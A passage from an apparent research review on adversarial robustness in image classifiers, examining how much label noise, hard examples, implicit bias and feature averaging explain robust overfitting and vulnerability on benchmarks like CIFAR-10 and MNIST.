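Dong, Xu and colleagues make a more defensible version of the argument. They argue that the usual one-hot label, which puts all the probability on one class, is too confident for images near a class boundary, and that memorizing such labels causes robust overfitting. They added a term to the training loss that discourages overconfident predictions and found that it removed most of the overfitting. In a later comparison by Lee and colleagues, this method, called temporal ensembling, raised accuracy from 56.4% to 58.3% under PGD and from 51.8% to 52.8% under a stronger adaptive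 attack. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 87.2% to 85.8%.

*NoiLIn* (2021) reports that injecting wrong labels can improve adversarial training, which seems to conflict with evidence that noisy labels harm it. The method picks new wrong labels in every epoch and injects more of them once robust overfitting begins. The two results may be compatible because a network cannot memorize a label that keeps changing.

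For example, suppose that in each epoch every CIFAR-10 image has a 10% chance of receiving a random label. Over many epochs, an image of a cat is labeled "cat" about 91% of the time and each of the other nine classes 1% of the time. The usual classification loss is linear in the label, so on average the network trains on a soft label with a probability of 0.91 for "cat". (This ignores the label's effect on the attacker's choice of perturbation.) Noise that changes every epoch therefore resembles label smoothing, a standard technique that moves a little probability from the recorded class to the others. With fixed noise at the same rate, 9% of the images would each keep one wrong label throughout training, and a network could memorize each of them.

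However, soft labels cannot fully explain robust overfitting, since Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that it also occurs in noise-free linear models.

### Hard examples whose labels are right

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of hard examples directly by adversarially training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 after removing either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the last column gives accuracy under the adaptive attack.

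| Training images | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the training set made the network more robust, although adversarial training normally benefits from more data. The gain was modest, about 1.6 points, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 2.5 points, which suggests that the hard images contained useful information.

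A second experiment gives stronger evidence that most of their labels were right. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the hardest or only the easiest 10,000 images:

| Training images | Ordinary training, unperturbed | Adversarial training, unperturbed | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

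With ordinary training, a network learns almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, which would be very surprising if many of the hard images had wrong labels. With adversarial training, it learns almost nothing from the hard images, and its accuracy under attack is below the 10% expected from guessing. A small perturbation seems able to reverse the patterns that identify the class in these images.

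An adversarially trained network can still fit hard images if they are part of a larger training set. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images was up to 100% when they were included in training and 0% when they were left out. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them. By the logic of the memorization score, the hard images are extreme cases, because training on the rest of the data doesn't help a network predict their labels under attack.

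Lee and colleagues explain the harm with a linear model. Normal examples contain a robust feature, which equals the label $\pm1$ times a strength $a$, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Hard examples instead contain a memorization feature, which is strong in training examples and weak in new ones. After adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples, the weights on the robust and memorization features are in the ratio $m$ to $n$.

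Their theorem states that accuracy on normal examples falls as $n$ grows, both with and without an attack. In their formulas, this decline depends on a constant offset in the classifier, which balanced classes would not produce, and the attacker does not touch the memorization feature. If we remove the offset and let the attacker shift both features by $\rho$, accuracy on normal examples under attack becomes

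$$\Phi\!\left(a-\rho\Big(1+\frac nm\Big)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below the given value. With $a=2$ and $\rho=1$, accuracy is 84% without hard examples and 77% when there is one for every four normal ones. Without an attack, it is 98% in both cases. The memorization feature is absent from normal test images and so does no harm until an attacker adds it. The minimum-norm interpolator fails in the same way when it uses weak features to fit wrong labels, but here every label is correct.

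The model assumes that hard examples contain no robust feature, but doesn't explain why they lack one. It shows how memorizing these examples could reduce robustness, and the experiments show that real hard images behave roughly as the model assumes.

Hardness also depends on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% of images partway through training raised accuracy under the adaptive attack from 51.8% to 52.6% at a budget of 8/255 and from 72.0% to 72.6% at 4/255, but lowered it from 83.0% to 82.7% at 2/255. An image can help a network at a small budget, where its class remains recognizable after perturbation, and harm it at a larger one.

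*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu et al., 2021) had already divided atypical examples into benign and harmful ones. In its experiments, memorizing atypical images improved accuracy on unperturbed atypical test images but hardly improved it under attack. Memorizing some of them also reduced accuracy on typical images. For example, a bird that closely resembles an aeroplane could pull the decision boundary into the region where ordinary aeroplanes lie, while a bird with unusual plumage, unlike any other image in the data, would not.

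Li and colleagues state more generally in their survey that memorizing atypical examples improves accuracy and fairness but undermines robustness. However, they also describe a test by Carlini and colleagues that separates valid rare examples from outliers partly by how much accuracy they lose under attack; the valid ones lose less. Rarity alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing which images a robust network should not fit.

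### Softer labels for harder images

Deleting images is a crude remedy, since it also discards what they teach about unperturbed data. Lee and colleagues instead give softer labels to harder images. If $s_i$ is the difficulty of image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the image's own class receives the probability

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i,$$

and the other classes share the rest. The easiest image keeps a one-hot label, while the hardest puts only $\lambda$ on its class. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under the adaptive attack from 51.8% to 54.0% and left accuracy on unperturbed images almost unchanged, at 87.1%. Smoothing every label by the same average amount raised accuracy under attack only to 52.0%.

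The comparison with uniform smoothing holds the total amount of smoothing constant, so it shows that soft labels help mainly when they are applied to images the network would otherwise have to memorize. This is evidence against any theory in which one-hot labels are equally harmful for all images.

The measured benefit depends on the attack. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under the stronger adaptive attack. Much of the apparent gain under PGD therefore came from adversarial examples that PGD failed to find.

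### Labels that a network has no robust way to predict

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found similar images while studying why a more robust teacher network often does not produce a more robust student. In adversarial distillation, the student network trains on perturbed images but learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher instead of one-hot labels.

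Lee and Chung looked for CIFAR-10 training images that robust networks consistently get wrong. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random starting points each. They examined each network at the epoch with its highest test accuracy under attack, before robust overfitting set in. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 of that architecture's networks misclassified it.

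| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Images that all 60 networks got right |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The larger networks, lower in the table, have far fewer unlearnable images. Lee and Chung attribute this to the limited capacity of small networks, not to corrupted data. For most of these images, they are probably right that the labels are correct, since other networks predict them.

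But these are training images, and a larger network may get more of them right by memorizing more before its peak. Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests this happens, because a WRN-28-10 that had never seen the 5,000 hardest images got none of them right under attack. The values in the last column also don't increase with network size, although one would expect them to if larger networks reliably learned more robust features. Testing each image on networks trained without it would separate learning from memorization.

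The theory behind the study shows how a correct label can have the same effect as a wrong one. Each image in the theoretical model consists of several patches, one with a signal that determines the class and the rest with Gaussian noise. Most images use a signal that the student can detect. A few use a different signal that the student cannot detect, because its weights are constrained not to respond to that signal. The student cannot predict the labels of these few images better than chance from what it can detect, so fitting them requires memorizing the noise in their other patches, just as it would if the labels were random.

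Lee and Chung prove that a two-layer student first learns the detectable signal. Once it confidently classifies the images with that signal, their gradients fade. If the training set has no images with undetectable signals, learning effectively stops there and adversarial risk goes to zero. Otherwise, the remaining gradients come from those unlearnable images and drive the student to memorize their noise. An attacker can then add the memorized pattern to an ordinary test image and overpower its signal. This raises adversarial risk on ordinary images to at least about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. Few unlearnable images are needed, between a constant number and roughly the logarithm of the input dimension.

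The teacher determines whether the student memorizes. Let $p$ be the probability that the student gives to the recorded label and $q$ the teacher's probability. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is

$$p-q.$$

A student that cannot detect the signal starts with $p=1/2$. If the teacher is also undecided ($q=1/2$), the gradient is zero and the student has nothing to memorize. A confident teacher has $q$ close to 1, so the gradient is about $-1/2$, the same as for a one-hot label. A teacher that recognizes signals the student cannot detect is therefore more robust itself but can make the student less robust.

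Two assumptions make the theorem hard to apply to real images. First, the input dimension must be at least about the square of the number of training images, which for CIFAR-10 would be 2.5 billion instead of 3,072. Second, training perturbations change only the signal patch, while the attacker at test time may change every patch. Lee and Chung present this restriction on training as an idealization that favours the student, but it also removes a defence, because real adversarial training would perturb the noise patches too and so discourage the student from relying on them.

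Their experiments on real images do not share this weakness. They took CIFAR-10 images that all the networks had learned and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. In ResNet-18 networks, robust overfitting increased with the share of unlearnable images under both PGD training and distillation from a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, accuracy under attack held steady even at 20%. The student's training accuracy under attack then levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the student did not fit some of the unlearnable images.

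They also compared two public robust networks as teachers, averaging results over five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by its entropy, which is 0 when the teacher is fully confident and about 2.3 when it gives all ten classes equal probability. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The last column gives the drop from the best epoch to the last under a PGD attack.

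| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student on unperturbed images | Student under AutoAttack | Drop due to robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 1.882 | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

Two teachers can differ in many ways besides their entropy, but across a wider collection of public models, the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images correlated strongly with the student's robustness. The teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with the student's. Teachers that are uncertain about every image might produce the same correlation with entropy, but Lee and colleagues found that softening all labels equally barely helped, which makes this explanation less likely.

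The uncertain teacher raised accuracy under attack by about ten points, with no labels corrected and no loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. Lee and colleagues gained far less by deleting hard images. Some of the 1,559 images that every WRN-34-10 failed on may still be mislabelled. Inspecting them by hand would show how much of the remaining harm comes from annotators' mistakes and how much from correct labels that these networks cannot predict robustly.

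## Vulnerability that appears with no label noise

Even a dataset with no wrong labels can produce a vulnerable classifier. Theorists have proved this for linear models and small neural networks, including cases where a robust model fits the same data. They also identified other causes of vulnerability that may operate in real networks alongside fitted noise.

### Linear regression with perfect labels

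Donhauser and colleagues studied linear regression in which every label is exactly $x\cdot\theta^*$. The true weight vector $\theta^*$ has length 1, the features are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, and there are more features than examples.

The minimum-norm interpolator fits all these correct labels but still differs from the true function, because the training inputs span only part of the space and the interpolator is the projection of $\theta^*$ onto that part. Its error has two components. $A$ is how far the fitted weight along the true direction falls short of 1, and $B$ is the length of the vector of fitted weights in directions that don't affect the true label.

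Donhauser and colleagues allow the attacker only perturbations perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so the true value never changes. The adversarial risk is then

$$A^2 + B^2 + 2\rho\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;B\sqrt{A^2+B^2} + \rho^2B^2.$$

The standard risk, $A^2+B^2$, counts both errors equally, but the attacker can exploit only $B$. A ridge penalty shrinks all the weights, which increases $A$ and reduces $B$. Without noise, the standard risk is lowest with no penalty, but the adversarial risk can be lowest with a positive penalty because $B$ falls faster than $A$ rises.

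The following values come from their formulas, for four times as many features as examples:

| Model | $A^2$ | $B^2$ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under attack, the interpolator does slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero, and the difference grows with the attack budget. At a budget of $\rho = 2$, the interpolator's adversarial risk is 2.7, while the zero model's is still 1. Simulations with 1,000 examples closely matched the theory.

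Label noise would make the interpolator only a little worse in this example. Noise with variance 0.2, the value in their noisy simulations, raises its adversarial risk at $\rho = 0.4$ from 1.02 to about 1.15. Most of the risk comes from having too few examples to determine the weights.

Donhauser and colleagues did not train these regression models adversarially, saying that adversarial training prevents interpolation. According to Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold result, it does so only for larger training budgets.

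### Two meanings of robust

In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang seem to contradict this result. They remark that an interpolator fitted to noise-free data is always robust, and conclude that the vulnerability in their model comes from fitting noise.

The two papers use different standards for robustness. Hao and Zhang let the attacker move an input in any direction, including along $\theta^*$, so even the true function has an adversarial risk of $\rho^2\|\theta^*\|^2$. They ask whether a model's risk stays bounded. Without noise it does, because the interpolator's weight vector is at most as long as the true one. In the example above, the interpolator's weight vector has a squared length of 0.25, so a perturbation of size 0.4 changes its prediction by at most 0.2. A perturbation of the same size can change the true function's value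 by 0.4.

Donhauser and colleagues compare models with a true function whose adversarial risk is zero, so any change in a model's output under a permitted perturbation counts as a failure. The interpolator has a gentler slope than the true function, but part of that slope points in the wrong direction.

Hao and Zhang call the effect in Donhauser and colleagues' model "mild", which is fair because a shortage of clean data can't make the adversarial risk grow without limit, the way fitted noise can. The regression result also doesn't explain why accurate models are vulnerable, because the interpolator in the example has a standard risk of 0.75 before any attack.

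### Classification without noise

Donhauser and colleagues also studied linear classifiers trained adversarially under the maximum norm. In their setup, the true label depends only on the sign of one feature, and all training labels are correct. If training continues without regularization, it converges to the classifier that keeps the perturbed training inputs as far as possible from the decision boundary. A ridge penalty gave lower standard and adversarial risks, and so did early stopping in their simulations. The unregularized classifier kept getting worse after reaching 100% training accuracy under attack.

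Dong, Liu and Shang argued that adversarial training of image classifiers creates its own label noise. This can also happen in this model, where a training budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary while their labels stay the same. Donhauser and colleagues tested whether this noise caused the robust overfitting by repeating the training with perturbations that never change the decisive feature. The adversarial risk was nearly the same and regularization still helped, so robust overfitting in this model requires neither wrong labels in the data nor wrong labels created by training.

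Their proof gives exact values for the risks but doesn't explain them intuitively. They conjecture that the unregularized classifier spreads its weights over too many features. Under the maximum norm, the attacker gains $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the irrelevant features, which makes many tiny weights worse than a few larger ones.

For example, suppose a classifier has 8,000 features and a weight vector of length 1, with 99% of the squared length on the decisive feature. It misclassifies about 3% of unperturbed inputs. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other features, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift the score by about 0.9, and the adversarial risk is about 63%. If that 1% is all on one of them, the adversarial risk is less than 4%. In simulations, classifiers with less concentrated weights were less robust, which supported the conjecture.

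Wrong labels could improve robustness in this model. With 8,000 features and 1,000 examples, flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the adversarial risk of the unregularized classifier. With enough wrong labels, no linear classifier could fit every training point under attack, so training no longer converged to the harmful solution. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend this as a defence because a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better.

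They also looked for the effect in neural networks, using MNIST images of the digits 1 and 3. To remove doubtful images, they trained networks of three sizes on the full MNIST training set and discarded every image that any network took more than 100 epochs to fit. This should remove most mislabelled digits, because networks fit wrong labels late. It also removes many atypical digits. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Accuracy under attack was still clearly higher with early stopping than at the end of training.

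Early stopping also made networks more robust in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels. Because it helped on cleaned data too, an improvement from early stopping does not by itself show that a network was fitting label noise.

### How small weights can make a network fragile

Theorists have found a different mechanism in two-layer neural networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

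*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) compares two networks that fit the same data. The data consists of $d$ training inputs, half in each class. Each input has a single nonzero coordinate of size $\sqrt d$, in a different position for each input. With $d = 10{,}000$, every input has length 100.

In the first network, each unit is active only near one training input, because a negative bias keeps it off elsewhere. A perturbation shorter than 50 cannot change the prediction at any training input. The second network has weights half as large and no biases, and it gives the same scores at the training inputs, 1 for one class and −1 for the other. But at each training input, every unit except the one for that input is exactly at the threshold for switching on.

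An attacker can start from an input with score 1 and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class. Each corresponding unit lowers the score by 0.0004, so together they lower it by 2, to −1. The length of this perturbation is 2.8.

Training tends towards networks like the second one. With standard classification losses, if gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) fits the data, it converges to a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights among all networks whose scores are at least 1 on the correct side. Small weights keep the training inputs far from the decision boundary in a linear classifier, but they can put them close to it in a two-layer network.

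Vardi and colleagues prove this for $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with both classes well represented. A robust network exists that requires a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$ to flip any training input. Gradient flow instead converges to a network in which a perturbation of order

$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

flips every one of them, however many units the network has. For about $\sqrt d$ random inputs, this is roughly $d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 dimensions, that means about 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The same perturbation, with its sign adjusted, works on every training input and on every network that gradient flow could reach from those data. Attacks on real networks often have both properties.

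This theorem is only weak evidence about clean data. It concerns perturbations of the training inputs, not new inputs, and holds for any labels, including random ones. Vardi and colleagues assigned every label at random in their experiments, so the networks had only noise to learn. The effect persisted with larger training sets than the theorem covers. With up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, a small perturbation still flipped the network's prediction on at least 92% of the training inputs.

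### Accurate networks trained on correctly labelled clusters

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limitations. Their inputs form $k$ Gaussian clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. Every input in a cluster has the same, correct label. The training set must include every cluster, which takes only slightly more than $k$ examples, but it may be much larger.

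If gradient flow fits these data, it converges to a network with small standard risk, whatever the network's width. Changing a robust network's prediction on a new input would take a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$, but a much smaller one is enough for the network that gradient flow finds. Again, a single perturbation direction works for all inputs and all networks trained on such data.

This is a counterexample to the idea that vulnerability requires label noise. The labels are correct, the trained network is accurate, and the classes are far apart. It also limits what we can infer from Bubeck and Sellke's law, which gives the number of parameters needed to fit noisy data smoothly. A network can have more than enough parameters to be robust and still end up fragile, because training does not produce the robust solution.

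### Why training averages the clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that the fragile network's units align with the average of all the cluster centres in a class, instead of with individual centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for exactly perpendicular centres and a network whose second layer is fixed.

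Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with centres of length 100. The averaging network has one unit that sums the input's inner products with the 50 centres of the first class, and another that does the same for the second class. At a centre of the first class, the first unit outputs 10,000 and the second outputs 0. An attacker subtracts 1% of each first-class centre from the input and adds 1% of each second-class centre. This lowers the first unit's output by 5,000 and raises the second's by 5,000, making them equal. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction changes the prediction.

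This perturbation has length 10, or $\sqrt{d/k}$ in general. The midpoint between two cluster centres is about 71 units from each, so a classifier could in principle withstand much larger perturbations. A network with a separate unit for each cluster does withstand them. The length-10 perturbation lowers the output of the correct cluster's unit by only 1%, and a negative bias keeps the 50 units of the other class switched off.

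Both networks classify unperturbed inputs almost perfectly. The labels only distinguish the two classes, so a network can fit them without telling apart the clusters within each class. Li, Pan and colleagues show that the averaging is already present early in training, so early stopping is unlikely to prevent it.

Their theorem requires the number of dimensions to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is about ten billion for ten clusters. The effect seems to need fewer, because the units also learned averages in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. The same happened when they retrained the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network to separate the first five classes from the other five. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that feature averaging is one of the main causes of adversarial vulnerability in deep networks, but they do not measure how much of that vulnerability it explains.

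Min and Vidal kept the data and training method and changed only the units. In a network with inputs of length 1, their unit with weight vector $w$ outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\,\cos^{p-1}(w,x),$$

where $\cos(w,x)$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. With $p = 1$, this is an ordinary ReLU unit. With $p = 3$, a unit aligned with one cluster centre is unaffected at that centre, but a unit aligned with the average of 50 centres has its output reduced by a factor of 50. Averaging therefore stops being an effective way to fit the data.

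For $k$ clusters with centres of length 1, Min and Vidal prove that a classifier built from class averages fails at a budget of about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.1 for 100 clusters, while one built from individual centres withstands budgets up to about 0.71. They conjecture that training with $p$ of 3 or somewhat more leads to the second classifier, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. On real datasets, two-layer networks with the new units were much more robust than ordinary ones. The labels were the same for both, so label noise cannot account for the difference.

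### Networks that have not fitted anything

Adversarial perturbations exist even before training. Vardi and colleagues summarize a series of proofs that, in ReLU networks with random weights, small Euclidean perturbations can change the output at any given input. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved this for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks in general, and Bartlett and colleagues (2021) extended it to many networks of fixed depth.

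A random linear function gives some intuition for these results. If its weight vector has length 1 and a $d$-dimensional input has length $\sqrt d$, the output typically has a magnitude of about 1, however large $d$ is. A perturbation of length 1 along the weight vector is then usually enough to change the output's sign. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, that perturbation is about 2% of the input's length.

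The random-network results show that a network can be sensitive to small perturbations without having fitted any labels. However, an untrained two-class classifier is wrong about half the time, so its adversarial risk would be high even without this sensitivity. Training also changes the weights, and Vardi and colleagues caution that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones. Their theorem and that of Frei and colleagues are more relevant to classifiers in use because they describe the networks that training converges to.

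### Boundaries that are simpler than robustness requires

Sanyal and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 is about label noise, also proved a result for clean labels. In their Theorem 2, the inputs lie in small discs around points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. The label depends on whether those coordinates add up to an even or odd number. The discs lie along a diagonal, around points such as (3, 3) and (3, 4), so a straight line can separate the classes.

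Suppose the discs have a radius of 0.2 and the diagonal is long. The best separating line runs about 0.35 from each centre, so it is about 0.15 from the nearest inputs. A classifier that rounds each input to the closest whole-number point and checks whether the sum is even can withstand perturbations of up to 0.3. Both classifiers have zero standard risk, but if the inputs are spread evenly over each disc, an attacker with a budget just under 0.3 can change the line's predictions for about a third of them and none of the rounding classifier's predictions.

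The theorem itself guarantees much less, an adversarial risk of at least 0.05% for linear classifiers that fit the data. It shows that two classifiers can fit the same correct labels and differ in robustness, but not that the difference must be large.

Sanyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary training favours the simpler boundary. They trained three small networks on clean two-dimensional data and found that the decision boundaries passed unnecessarily close to some inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier left a much wider margin. But the same classifier can be extremely vulnerable when labels are wrong, as in the one-dimensional example with flipped labels. Which classifier is more robust can therefore depend on whether the labels are clean.

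### More detailed labels

If networks are vulnerable because they do not distinguish the subgroups within a class, labels that identify those subgroups should make them more robust. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to broader groups, such as trees. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad labels and another on the 100 detailed ones. They added the second network's scores for the detailed classes in each group to get its broad prediction. The second network had a lower adversarial error on the broad classes at every perturbation budget they tried.

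Fitting less label noise is unlikely to explain why the network trained on detailed labels was more robust than the one trained on broad labels. An oak labelled as a maple has a wrong detailed label but a correct broad one, since both are trees, so the detailed labels contain at least as many mistakes as the broad ones. Part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy on unperturbed images.

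Li, Pan and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet18 networks on two-class tasks. The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate the first five classes from the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust on these tasks than networks trained on only two.

Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that, when the clusters are perpendicular and training uses the cluster labels, gradient descent learns each centre separately, and the resulting two-class prediction withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ instead of failing at $\sqrt{d/k}$. This improvement depends on the inductive bias of gradient descent as well as the labels. They constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly but still fails at $\sqrt{d/k}$, because each of its units combines one centre with the sum of all the centres in its class.

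### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found evidence of another cause in real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they perturbed training images slightly so that a trained network assigned them to other classes, then labelled each image with its new class. A person might see a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" and take it for label noise. Yet new networks trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance.

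At least some of the perturbations must contain non-robust features, which are fragile patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary photographs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, such as regions around wrong labels it had fitted, they would have contained no information about real cats, and the new networks would have had nothing useful to learn.

The experiment shows that fitted label noise cannot explain all adversarial examples in image classifiers. It doesn't show how many of them depend on non-robust features, and Nakkiran's example with black and white squares proves that fitted noise can produce adversarial examples when the data has no non-robust features.

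The experiment also does not settle whether the fragility comes from the images or from how networks use them. In the cluster model, the difference between the two class averages is a non-robust feature because it classifies clean inputs almost perfectly but a small perturbation can reverse its output. It is fragile only because the network has merged many cluster centres, each of which would be robust if used separately. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that real networks similarly combine many local, meaningful features of an image into one that is predictive but easy to disturb. If they are right, correcting wrong labels would not remove this fragility, but more detailed labels could reduce it.

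## How much vulnerability on ordinary benchmarks label noise explains

Injected label noise can make a network more vulnerable, but networks can also be vulnerable when every label is correct. Researchers have measured how common label mistakes are in ordinary training data and how vulnerable the networks are, but nobody appears to have corrected the training labels of a standard benchmark, retrained the same network and attacked it. The share of a network's vulnerability that comes from these mistakes therefore has to be inferred from less direct evidence.

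### Audits of benchmark labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten common datasets. They estimated the probability of every class for each image, using a network that had not seen that image's label. From these estimates they worked out how often one class is labeled as another, and flagged the images whose labels looked least plausible. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each flagged image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

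| Test set | Images | Flagged | Counted as wrong | Error rate | Workers agreed on another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

The workers saw only flagged images, so the audit may have missed some mistakes. But not every label that failed the check is plainly wrong. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 images that failed, the workers agreed on a different class for only 18 and reached no majority on another 32.

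A wrong test label distorts the measured error but cannot make a network vulnerable, because the network never trains on it. The mistakes that matter for vulnerability are in the training sets, which Northcutt and colleagues did not audit, and no comparable audit appears to have been published. If training labels are as reliable as test labels, there are about 90 mistakes among MNIST's 60,000 training images, 270 in CIFAR-10, 2,900 in CIFAR-100 and 75,000 in ImageNet's 1.28 million.

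Some indirect evidence suggests that the training sets contain similar mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the recorded labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The networks presumably learned these mistakes from similar ones in their training data.

Sanyal and colleagues inspected by hand the training images that robust networks got wrong, and concluded that label noise is "not at all uncommon" in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their method finds mistakes well but does not measure what fraction of labels are wrong. If the audited rates also hold for the training sets, less than 1% of labels are wrong in each dataset, compared with about 9% in Paleka and Sanyal's experiment with uniform noise on CIFAR-10.

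### Adversarial error before anyone adds noise

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attacked ordinary networks trained on the original labels. They used PGD and a somewhat stronger multi-targeted attack, which perturbs each image towards every wrong class in turn. They measured the perturbation budgets in the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

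| Dataset | Budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Error under multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 0.8% | 40.2% | 52.7% |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 0.5% | 14.0% | 18.7% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 4.2% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 6.5% | 92.1% | 95.8% |

Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class version of ImageNet, which Yang and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacks succeed on most images even though they can change each pixel value by at most 0.005, which is little more than one grey level out of 255.

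At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), adversarial error is already 100% without added label noise, so an experiment at this budget could not show whether noise does harm. The injected-noise experiments are informative only at much smaller budgets. For example, the 80% error that Paleka and Sanyal read off the curve for 10% noise occurs at a budget of 0.004, about an eighth of the usual one.

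Below the ceiling, the share of vulnerability that noise explains is still ambiguous, because an image can be vulnerable for more than one reason. Suppose noise alone would make 30% of images vulnerable and other causes alone would make 50% vulnerable. If the two are independent, the network errs on 65% of images under attack. Correcting the labels would lower the error by 15 points, to 50%, so noise explains 23% of the error if we count only the part that correcting the labels would remove. It explains 46%, or 30 of the 65 points, if we count every image that noise alone would make vulnerable.

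Two networks may both fail on every image at a perturbation size of 8/255, even though one withstands perturbations twice as large as the other does. Researchers can detect this difference by measuring the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image.

### Distances between differently labelled images

In the general proofs, an attacker moves a test input onto a mislabelled training point. This can happen on a benchmark only if a training image with a different label lies within the perturbation budget of the test image. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, again in the maximum norm. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset.

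| Dataset | Usual budget | Between training images | From test to training images | From test to training images, all labels random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

These distances use the recorded labels, so they account for wrong labels. A cat in the test set and a nearby training cat mislabelled "dog" would count as a differently labelled pair. In CIFAR-10, the closest test and training images with different labels are 0.220 apart, seven times the budget. An attacker therefore cannot turn any CIFAR-10 test image into a training image mislabelled as another class, yet the attack succeeds on all 10,000 test images.

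Yang and colleagues left out a few images before calculating these minimums. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images appear under both the cat and dog labels. These are clear cases of label noise, but far too few to explain error rates above 90%.

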